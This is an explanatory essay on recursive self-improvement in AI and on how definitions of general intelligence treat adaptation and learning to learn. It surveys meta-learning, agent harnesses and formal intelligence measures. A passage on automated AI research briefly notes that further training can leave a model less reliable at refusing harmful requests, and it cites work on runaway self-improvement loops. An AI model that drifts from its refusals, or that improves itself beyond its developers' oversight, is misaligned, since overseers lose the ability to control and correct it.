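# Whether AI systems can improve their own capacity to adapt, and what that means for defining and forecasting general intelligence

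## What does it mean for a system to improve its own capacity to adapt?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system adapts when it changes its behaviour to solve a problem that nobody prepared it for. For example, a chess program adapts to a rule change if it works out the new rule from a few lost games instead of continuing to lose. Machine learning is the field that studies how programs do this by learning skills from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. A harder question is whether a system can get better at adapting, and whether it can do so on its own.

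In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could also design a machine better than itself. He called the expected result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later took up the idea as recursive self-improvement. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky meant self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than only its performance at a task.

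That contrast now matters for two practical disputes. The first is over what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the broad ability that many AI companies say they are trying to build. Some proposed definitions depend on how well a system adapts. The second is over how soon AGI will arrive. If AI systems contribute to their own improvement, their abilities may not keep growing at the rate they did when people did all the work.

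### Performing, learning, and learning to learn

Suppose two programs, A and B, learn new board games by studying example games. A needs 100 examples to reach a good club standard in any game. B needs 100 examples for its first game, 50 for its second and 25 for its third. Both programs can learn a game they have never seen, and they end up playing all three equally well, but only B has become better at learning. This is second-order improvement, a gain in the ability to adapt rather than in skill at one task.

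Second-order improvement is easily confused with fast learning. A program C that needs 25 examples for every game from the start would learn the three games from 75 examples, while B needed 175. But C shows no second-order improvement, because it needs as many examples for the last game as for the first. B's running total would fall below C's only if B kept halving the number of examples it needs until about its eighth game. By then it would need less than one example per game, so the halving has to stop around there.

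B's record also has more than one possible explanation. Its third game may have been easy, or it may have resembled the first, so that B reused some useful openings without learning to study any better. One way to check is to give the same new game to B as it was at the beginning and to B as it is now, and count the examples each version needs. Because both versions play the same game, an easy game can't explain a difference between them. To rule out reused openings, the new game must also be unlike the earlier ones.

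Machine-learning researchers use the term meta-learning for training that aims at B's kind of progress, in which a program learns from many tasks how to learn the next one faster. But in most meta-learning, people choose the tasks and write the procedure that turns practice into faster learning. B might have contributed nothing but its practice games to becoming a better learner. We therefore need to establish both whether such a system's capacity to adapt has grown and whether the system itself caused that growth.

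### How a language model learns, and where it can adapt

Most of the systems discussed here contain a large language model, which is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A training program feeds the network text from books, web pages and computer code, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network predicts well and has also learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers usually train it further on sample answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program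 makes whatever led to success more likely. All of this requires compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment with models.

In ordinary use, a model computes its output without changing its weights. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a loop in which the model computes scores for the next token from the user's prompt and the tokens so far, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added.

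Developers have several reasons for leaving the weights alone after release. Many customers share one set of weights, so the model could reveal to one customer something it learned from another. Updating weights also takes extra compute. New training can damage the results of earlier training, and Gong, Bi and colleagues warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) that a model may gain capability from further training while becoming less reliable at refusing harmful requests. Developers also could never finish testing a model that kept changing. Leaving the weights alone is still a choice, and developers may revise it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning after their training ends, as Axios reported in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026).

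An AI system can adapt in several ways even when its model's weights are fixed. Suppose an office assistant built on a language model keeps putting the wrong tax code on one client's invoices. If a user corrects it, it gets the code right for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is now part of the text from which the model predicts, but the correction is lost when the conversation ends. If the assistant can write files, it can save a note about the client, or a small program that looks up the code, and use that the next week. Someone (possibly the assistant) can also rewrite the harness, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns, so that every invoice is checked before it goes out. The developer can also change the weights by training the model further on corrected invoices. Or the developer's researchers may notice that their models are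 slow to learn local rules of any kind, and design the next model to learn them faster.

Researchers classify self-improving systems in much the same way. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, classify methods by which parts of a system change. The parts are the language model and a harness made up of tools, context (the text assembled for the model at each call), memory, skills (reusable packages of instructions) and code. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, classify the changes a system makes while in use by how long they last. A revised answer lasts only for the task. An adjustment to the weights, which a minority of experimental systems make during use, lasts for a session. Changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely.

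Whether a change improves a system's capacity to adapt does not depend on where in the system the change is made. A stored note with one client's tax code makes an assistant better at one task. A stored instruction to ask every new client for three old invoices before starting work makes it quicker with clients it has yet to meet, which is a modest second-order improvement even though no weights have changed. Conversely, a developer can retrain an entire model and make it better at invoices but no better at learning.

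### Which "self" improves?

Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the idea that runaway improvement is close, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that how people draw the boundary around a system affects what they can understand about its abilities. Sunehag gives the example of a controller program, used in many systems, that writes an intermediate prompt for the model, checks the answer and decides whether to try again. The prompt is the system's own work if the boundary includes both the controller and the model, but outside help if it includes only the model.

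A released model, considered as weights alone, can do almost nothing to improve its own capacity to adapt. It can adapt within a conversation, and might even adapt faster late in a long conversation than early on, but the next conversation starts from the same weights and retains none of this. That changes only if the model takes part in its own training, as in some experimental systems where a model writes the study material used to update its weights.

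If the harness counts as part of an AI system, then the system can, with some qualifications, improve its own capacity to adapt. It can keep notes, build tools and, if its developers allow it, edit the code that runs it. Some of those edits will help it learn to solve later problems faster. How much it can improve this way while its weights stay fixed is an empirical question.

A third boundary includes the whole company, with its staff, computers and models. A company can plainly improve its own capacity to adapt, and could do so before any AI system contributed, for example by inventing a better way of running experiments. The important question at this boundary is how much of the improvement the AI does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes AI agents (models working in a loop with tools) that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and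 carry out experiments at AI companies. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Much public disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement has begun comes from people using different boundaries, or demanding different degrees of independence within the widest one. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some leading companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others require the AI to work with full autonomy. The process is years old under the looser definition. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, told Fortune that researchers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthropic uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for a system that can design and develop its own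 successor entirely by itself, and its *When AI builds itself* states, "We are not there yet."

Some writers would not apply the term to the company. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, reserves it for direct self-modification by a system that can see into its own workings and gets fast feedback on each change. An AI agent doing research on a language model does not meet this definition, because the model is a black box to it, even when the model is a copy of itself. The agent may realise that its working memory is too small for research but not know how to enlarge it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include improvement that runs through people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. The broader usage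 seems more useful for forecasting, since a feedback loop can speed up progress whether or not it includes people. Lermen's distinction still bears on how fast the loop could run, because trial-and-error research on a black box is likely to be slower than editing a mechanism one understands.

### Repeated and recursive improvement

Suppose a company runs the same training program automatically every night, and each run raises its model's score on some test by two points. The gains are real and lasting, but this is only repeated improvement, because the program that produces them doesn't change. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in their September survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They count improvement as recursive only if it turns gains into a stronger capacity to produce later gains.

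The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, which works on the governance of self-improving systems, defines recursive self-improvement in two parts. An AI system must become able to improve its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable. It must then use the improved version to make further improvements, so that the gains compound. Krystal Jackson, who leads the initiative, writes in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* that one practical problem is how to tell routine AI development apart from genuine recursive self-improvement. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as compounding. Any company that uses this year's model to help build next year's is using an improved version to make further improvements, but that doesn't mean those further improvements come more easily as a result.

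A bit of notation helps here. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the improver. If X is the thing under improvement, I the improver and Φ the feedback it works from, each round has the form

X₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ).

In the nightly training program, I is the same for every k. In a recursive loop, I also changes, later rounds run the changed version, and that version works better.

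Showing that it is better takes some care. One might expect to see it in the size of the gains, with two points the first night, three the next and then four. But a run of growing gains could come from extra compute, or from a lucky stretch of easy problems. Shrinking gains prove little either, since an improver can get better while the remaining problems get harder faster. What is needed is the check from the board-game example, with improvers in place of players. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which is about AI that acts in the physical world, expresses it in symbols. Let L be a learner, P a procedure that trains learners on a fixed budget, and J a score. A system acts better after a change if J(L′) > J(L). A new procedure P′ teaches better than P only if

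J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)),

with the same starting learner L₀ and the same resources on both sides.

This comparison has been run in few experiments. Liu and colleagues describe one in which an updated improver gained 7.2 points in its second round, while the old improver gained 4.9 from the same starting system with the same budget. Over five rounds, the updated improver gained 26.2 points and the old one 20.7, but the gain per round declined for both. So an improver can get better without progress speeding up. In another experiment, the original and new improvers scored almost the same, at about 0.780 and 0.782, so the result is inconclusive.

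Even a clear win in such a test would establish only a single step. Sunehag describes a positive "recursive gain" as occurring when a system contributes to a successor that is more efficient at the next round of improvement, meaning that it needs less work for a similar advance or makes a bigger advance with the same resources. Sunehag counts this as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a whole sequence of systems. Sunehag adds that progress can speed up over calendar time even while each advance takes more work than the last, because more people and machines are working on it. Faster progress at an AI company is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of recursion.

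Removing people from a loop does not make it recursive either. The AI Security Institute notes that "recursive self-improvement" is often used to mean full automation of AI research, with no human intervention. This usage conflates recursion with autonomy, and a system can have one without the other. Gong and colleagues distinguish how long a change lasts, how much of the system is open to change, and how much of the loop the system completes by itself, and note that these need not increase together. The nightly training program runs without people but is not recursive. A laboratory where staff approve every change could be recursive without being autonomous, if each model builds better research tools for making the next one. Actual research mostly involves little of either property. Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed describe improving a system against a fixed outside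 standard, typically with people auditing the outcome. Wu and colleagues find that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve the way they produce later ones, but that no study has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

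## How do definitions of general intelligence treat adaptation?

Many definitions of intelligence mention adaptation, but few mention self-improvement. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The two features that recur are success at some goal and the ability to cope with different goals and surroundings. The psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a related distinction in people between crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up, and fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. Some definitions of AGI are based on what a system can already do, and others on how well it manages something new.

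### Counting achievements

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on performance and leaves open how the systems acquired their skills. A model trained on the records of every common occupation would qualify if it did most of those jobs better than people do, even if it never learned anything further. Adaptation matters only where the work requires it. For example, a bookkeeper has to learn each new client's habits, so a system that couldn't do this would perform worse than human bookkeepers. But a developer could also meet that need by retraining the model every few months, and the definition doesn't distinguish such a model from one that learns on its own.

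In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score a system on ten broad abilities, which they take from a standard theory of human cognition and weight equally. The result is a profile that shows a poor memory even when the system is excellent at mathematics. Two of the ten abilities bear directly on adaptation: reasoning about unfamiliar problems on the spot, and storing new information for the long term. A released model that keeps nothing once a conversation ends would score lower on storage. The definition still measures performance, but that performance includes some learning.

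There is a good case for definitions like these, because whether AI displaces bookkeepers depends on whether it can do bookkeeping, however it learned to. But a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of anything beyond that skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why people tend to miss this. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who could learn chess could probably have learned many other things. The same inference fails for a machine whose programmers built in its ability to play chess. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

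### Achieving goals in unfamiliar environments

One response is to keep achievement as the measure but require it in so many different settings that nobody could prepare a system for them all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did this mathematically. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". At each step the agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well things are going. Almost any game, exam or job fits this form. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

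Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which the formula treats purely as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
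- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits, which give them weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that collects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores about 0.113. An agent that collects 0.8 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores about 0.101. Excelling in one complex environment adds very little to the score, which is why Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, below a crude program that only remembers which actions have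 produced reward.

The definition accounts for learning through V. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to find out while its rewards accumulate. Legg and Hutter give the example of a player who guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a player who notices this and switches to a better guess will collect more reward, especially if they notice early.

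Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence has no separate term for learning. An agent with an impossibly large table of precomputed answers would score as well as one that worked the answers out, and Legg and Hutter accept this. Universal intelligence therefore measures performance, under conditions where most of the performance has to come from learning. It barely measures improvement in the ability to learn, because the agent begins each environment with an empty history and carries nothing over from the last one. Learning to learn would raise an agent's score only within a single environment that contained a long series of tasks. The set of environments, E, includes some like this, but the formula gives them no extra weight.

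Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that gives the right output, and no general method can tell whether a shorter candidate that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that estimates can approach the true value but nobody can tell how close they are. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of randomly generated environments and replacing K with a complexity measure that also accounts for running time.

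A more basic criticism concerns the weights, which are a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of being intelligent, though they give a polynomial that also fits the four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Both answers fit the four numbers, so the preference for 10 is an assumption about what the world is like, and agents that share it get higher scores.

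Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language shifts every complexity by at most a fixed amount, and Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little for highly capable agents, though they concede that it can change which of two agents ranks higher. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, considers the problem much more serious, because a suitable choice of language can make any software agent score as optimal.

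*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, makes a different objection. It calls Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem. That objection seems weak against this formula, because the theorem treats all possible problems as equally likely, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. Their formula can also rank real systems even if none of them could reach the top score, which belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run.

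### Adapting with too little knowledge

AIXI would not count as intelligent under the definition that the AI researcher Pei Wang has defended since the 1990s. Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system can't look up the right answer and doesn't have the time or memory to work through every possibility, so it has to act on what it knows and revise that as evidence comes in. Wang designed a reasoning program, NARS, to work under these conditions.

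Wang describes intelligence as a meta-capability, meaning the capability to acquire and revise skills, as distinct from the skills themselves. This is ordinary learning, so a system could fully satisfy the definition even if its ability to adapt never changed.

Legg and Hutter find the clause about insufficient resources either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the clause adds nothing. If someone invented a computer without such limits, it would be odd to deny that the machine was intelligent. They add that a rat that could learn as well as a human would not seem more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

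The rat example doesn't seem to count against Wang's definition, because Wang doesn't rank systems by how few resources they use. The clause about insufficient knowledge and resources describes the circumstances in which a system needs to adapt. The computer with unlimited resources is a better objection, but its importance depends on the purpose of the definition. Someone forecasting the effects of AI should care about a machine that can do everything, whether or not it counts as intelligent. Researchers who study adaptation have reason to side with Wang, since a machine that already has every answer doesn't need to adapt.

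Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin objected that Wang's definition gives too little weight to success at tasks. Suppose a tutoring program revises its methods after every lesson, but its pupils keep failing. It is responding to experience, but we would hesitate to call it intelligent. Part of the objection disappears if adaptation means changing behaviour so as to succeed, as it does here. That still leaves open how much success is enough, and Wang gives neither a threshold nor a score.

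### Charging for knowledge and practice

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how different the test was from the training. In his formal model, an intelligent system practises a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen set of instructions for doing it, and only this program takes the test. Under this definition, intelligence belongs to the process that produced the chess-playing network rather than to the network itself.

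The score of a system is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ].

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and p(C) is the probability that the system goes through it. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that sometimes fails to learn loses marks. Chollet expresses the other three quantities as shares of the information in the shortest program that solves the task:

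- P, the priors, is the share that the system already contains before training.
- E, the experience, is the share that training supplies, counting at each step only information that is relevant and still new to the system. A slow learner that has to meet the same fact five times pays for it five times.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing when one has both the initial system and the simplest program that gets everything in training right. (Chollet's prose calls it the share "explained" by these, but his formula computes the share left unexplained.)

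Suppose the shortest adequate program for some card game is 100 bits long, and two systems, Quick and Slow, each start with 20 of those bits. There are 30 different lessons, and each contains one further useful bit. Quick absorbs each lesson the first time. Slow has to repeat many of them and gets through 80 lessons in all. They end up playing equally well. The 20 bits and the 30 lessons account for half of the program, so the other 50 bits are what the systems must bridge for themselves, and GD is 0.5. Setting ω, θ and p(C) to 1, the scores are

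Quick: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0

Slow: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

The two systems would tie on a test of playing strength, but Quick is twice as intelligent on this measure. A third system with the whole program built in would play just as well from the first day. Its GD would be zero because it has nothing left to learn, so its score would also be zero.

Nobody could calculate these numbers for a real task, because they rest on the same uncomputable notion of program length that Legg and Hutter use. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to fair comparison. Two systems should face the same range of tasks, start with similar knowledge and aim for the same standard. The more intelligent system is the one that reaches that standard with less experience. Chollet's ARC puzzles are an attempt to put this into practice, and their successors are now a common test of AI systems.

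This formula measures how well a system learns but not whether it is getting better at learning, because Chollet assumes for simplicity that the system begins every task with only its built-in priors. Scoring the same system before and after a long run of tasks would extend the formula to cover this. It would also distinguish better learning from the reuse of stored openings in the board-game example. Stored openings that help with the next game count as priors, so they would raise P and lower the program's score. If the program had become better at learning, E would fall while P stayed about the same.

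Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for using more information but not for using more computation, so a system that uses a month of computer time on ten examples can score as well as one that finds the pattern immediately. This omission matters more now than it did in 2019. Chollet acknowledges it and lists computation, time, energy and risk as factors that others might add.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his use of the word "general". Chollet considers only tasks within human experience and admits that the result is general only "in a limited sense", which they consider a contradiction in terms. Their more substantive objection is that a measure tied to human tasks would miss useful abilities that people lack.

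### How fast, and at what?

Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term AGI. They argue that people only seem general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player in history, yet an ordinary computer program easily beats him. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Musk and Hassabis are describing what a brain could do in principle, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it can do in a lifetime.

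Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a system capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks that people can't do. It doesn't have to do all of this at once. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and argue that the same AI shouldn't be used for both protein folding and folding laundry. They measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills.

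So SAI measures learning, but it also requires a very high level of final skill. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that speed makes progress easy to assess, whereas testing a definition like OpenAI's means working through an ever-growing list of tasks. It isn't clear that their definition avoids this problem, because someone still has to choose and test a sample of tasks to establish that a system can learn any task people can do. Speed is also ambiguous, because a system might need few examples but a lot of computation. And without Chollet's adjustment for priors, a system that has already trained on a thousand similar tasks will look like a fast learner. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify which tasks outside the human range count as useful.

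Bennett goes back to Wang's idea of adaptation with limited resources, but questions whether software can be intelligent by itself. If f₁ is the software, f₂ the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ the environment in which that behaviour succeeds or fails, then success is f₃(f₂(f₁)), and changing f₂ or f₃ can change it even if f₁ stays the same. For example, the same walking program may work with one pair of robot legs and fail with another. Bennett thinks Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both mistakenly score f₁ alone. He calls this mistake computational dualism, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. Language models raise a similar problem when their results depend on the harness, so anyone reporting a score should at least specify the hardware and harness used.

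In Bennett's own account, system A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can and more. He means this to cover how much data and energy a system needs as well. The comparison often gives no answer, because neither system is more adaptable if each can do something the other can't. Bennett defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. This "artificial scientist" would plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance exploring against using what it already knows. It could presumably also research its own methods of learning, but the definition doesn't require that.

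### Who does the adapting?

A system could score high on all these measures of learning even if its developers do much of the work of preparing it for each new task. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) focuses on the amount of that work and calls a system narrow if a person has to alter it whenever its circumstances change in a way that matters. By this standard, even very capable language models are mostly narrow, because people write their prompts, choose what information to retrieve for them and retrain them.

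The number to reduce is the number of hyperparameters, the settings that a person chooses for a system and that it doesn't work out for itself. A typical one is the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. Kriuk also counts the choice of network design and of prompt template. The adaptivity index of a system is

α = (1 − h / h_max) · ρ,

where h is the number of settings people must choose to use the system on a new task, h_max is the number for a specialised system that people have tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, a system that needs 5 and performs 95% as well scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A system that equals the specialist but needs 40 settings scores only 0.2.

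Kriuk presents artificial adaptive intelligence as a stage between narrow AI and AGI. An adaptive system would configure itself for each task, but people would still set its goals. AGI would also form its own goals, build new levels of abstraction and check its model of the world against reality. In Kriuk's account, meta-learning provides some of the methods needed for the adaptive stage, but it usually prepares a system for a known family of tasks and leaves the network's design fixed. Kriuk wants systems that detect when conditions have changed and reconfigure themselves without losing earlier skills.

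Unlike the other definitions, the index captures whether the system itself is responsible for its adaptation. But it has obvious weaknesses as a measure of intelligence. A system that needs a million examples scores the same as one that needs ten if people choose the same number of settings for each. Kriuk concedes that developers could game the index by turning their choices into fixed constants. The count also depends on whether any controller program that writes the system's prompts is treated as part of the system. Kriuk's book contains no new experiments, and Kriuk accepts that no system without hyperparameters yet exists, so the index is largely untested.

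The index measures how independently of people a system learns. A system that chooses its own learning procedure for each task comes closer to second-order improvement than anything in Chollet's formula. But it might choose equally well on its first task and its thousandth, and the index would be the same for both.

### Requiring the capacity itself to improve

A few older definitions do include second-order improvement. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", which could mean either learning skills or learning to learn. Peter Voss, an AI developer whose definition is also in Legg and Hutter's collection, was more explicit, writing that AGI requires a system that can acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills and "can improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning". Voss's sentence includes no test for this, but applying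 one of the measures above at two different times could provide part of one. People disagree about whether a definition of AGI should require this much.

| Definition | What it counts | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Performance | Ignores how the skill arose |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Ten abilities, against an educated adult | Performance, including some learning | Tied to human abilities |
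| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Performance that mostly requires learning | Uncomputable; depends on the weighting |
| Wang | Adapting with too little knowledge and resources | Learning | No score or threshold for success |
| Chollet | Skill gained relative to priors and experience | Learning | Uncomputable; ignores computing cost |
| Bennett | Tasks completed by software, body and environment together | Learning | Cannot rank many pairs of systems |
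| Goldfeder and colleagues | Speed of acquiring superhuman skills | Learning | No charge for prior knowledge |
| Kriuk | Settings that people no longer have to choose | Independence in learning | Ignores how much experience is needed |
| Voss | Improving one's own cognitive ability | Second-order improvement | No test given |

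## Should general intelligence require the ability to improve oneself?

Voss (2002) is unusual in making self-improvement a condition of AGI. *Essentials of general intelligence* describes general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", and adds that a machine will need to improve its own cognitive ability to achieve this. On this reading, self-improvement is a means to general intelligence rather than part of its definition. It could also be a consequence, if any system with enough general ability could improve itself. An argument for one of these relations doesn't establish the others.

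### Who gets the credit for a system's generality?

People are often impressed when a program solves a hard problem, but later doubt that it showed any intelligence. In *What is Meant by AGI?*, Xu (2024) argues that this doubt is often justified, because the developers solved the problem and the machine never had to acquire the knowledge it used. Xu therefore argues that intelligence requires learning, a requirement that a calculator doesn't meet but a microbe might. On this view, a typical model is intelligent during training but not afterwards, when it only applies what it learned.

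The argument for requiring self-improvement applies the same reasoning to the ability to learn. If programmers deserve the credit for a skill they put into a machine, they also deserve it for an ability to learn that they put into it. A system whose gains in adaptability all came from its designers would then be general only because of them, and only a system that improved its own adaptability would be general in its own right.

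The second step seems much weaker than the first. People didn't design their own capacity to learn. Natural selection did most of that, yet nobody concludes that natural selection, rather than people, has general intelligence. No system could fully meet the standard anyway, because its first improvement would have to use a capacity it hadn't made. Xu's original point avoids this problem. A learner acquires its skills through its own processing, whoever built the learning procedure. Xu requires only that AGI do this and be able to adapt to an open environment, where nobody has fixed in advance which problems will come up.

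Still, if a system depends on its designers to step in whenever its way of learning stops working, it will stay adaptable only as long as they keep doing so.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic metacognition

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in the position paper *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, turn this worry into an argument. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and they apply the term to the management of learning. It has three components, which they illustrate with an athlete taking up a new sport:

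- Metacognitive knowledge covers what the learner can do, what the task demands and which ways of learning tend to work. The athlete knows that her endurance is good, that her agility is poor and that the new sport needs ball handling.
- Metacognitive planning is deciding what to learn next and how. She works out a training plan that goes from basic drills to complex ones.
- Metacognitive evaluation is checking whether the learning is working and changing the plan if it isn't. She tracks how many of her passes succeed, and hires a coach when practising alone stops helping.

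Evaluation in this sense improves the player's training, whereas noticing a bad pass and correcting the next one improves her play.

In any self-improving system, someone or something has to do these jobs. Liu and van der Schaar call the metacognition extrinsic when people do them, usually by writing a fixed loop in advance, and intrinsic when the system does them itself. The distinction depends on who makes the decisions during learning, so an agent that plans its own learning because a person told it to still has intrinsic metacognition.

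Their example of a mostly extrinsic system is STaR, a 2022 method for teaching language models to reason. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program keeps the attempts that reached the right answer, and the model trains on those and tries again. People designed every part of the loop, and the model never assesses its own progress. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, directs more of its own learning. It keeps track of its abilities, chooses its next challenge and saves each new skill as a small program. It outperformed a version that followed a curriculum written by experts. But Voyager learns every skill by the same method, which people chose and it never revises.

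Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed loops to fail when the subject changes or when the system outgrows the loop. STaR's loop, for example, needs an answer key, so it would be little help in learning a fine motor skill. To see how a system could outgrow its loop, suppose a model marks its own essays and trains on the ones it marks highly. This works while the model is a better judge than writer, but once its writing has overtaken its judgement, the marks are no longer much use for training.

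The evidence for intrinsic metacognition is thin. Liu and van der Schaar compare three systems, which differ in many ways besides who manages the learning, and they call their observations preliminary. Letting the system manage its own learning might not solve the essay problem, because a model that can't tell which essays are good may be no better at telling which study methods are good. Liu and van der Schaar accept that language models often misjudge their own abilities and that a fully independent agent could get stuck in unproductive loops, so they favour sharing the work, for example by having people set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them.

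Even if their argument is right, it is about what lasting self-improvement requires, and a system might be generally intelligent without improving indefinitely. Managing one's own learning is also different from getting better at learning. A student could plan her revision sensibly every year and still need as many hours of study in her last year as in her first.

### People can't redesign their brains

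People are the standard example of general intelligence, and none of them has redesigned their own brain. If general intelligence required that, nobody would have it. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adds that people find even milder self-improvement hard, since it is much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. IQ scores did rise slowly over the last century, once one removes the rescaling that holds the average constant, but Walsh thinks improving one's own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago.

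One reply is that people improve how they learn without changing the design of their brains. A student who finds that testing herself works better than rereading will learn her next subject faster. Writing lets people learn from someone they will never meet, and universities and journals let them build on the work of thousands of such people. Yudkowsky makes this point about the whole species in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), writing that human civilization taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". Chollet had made a similar observation in the essay Yudkowsky was answering. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes a summary in which Chollet says that human intelligence is mostly contained in civilization, "a system that is already self-improving". Yudkowsky and Chollet disagreed about whether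 AI would improve itself explosively, which is a separate question.

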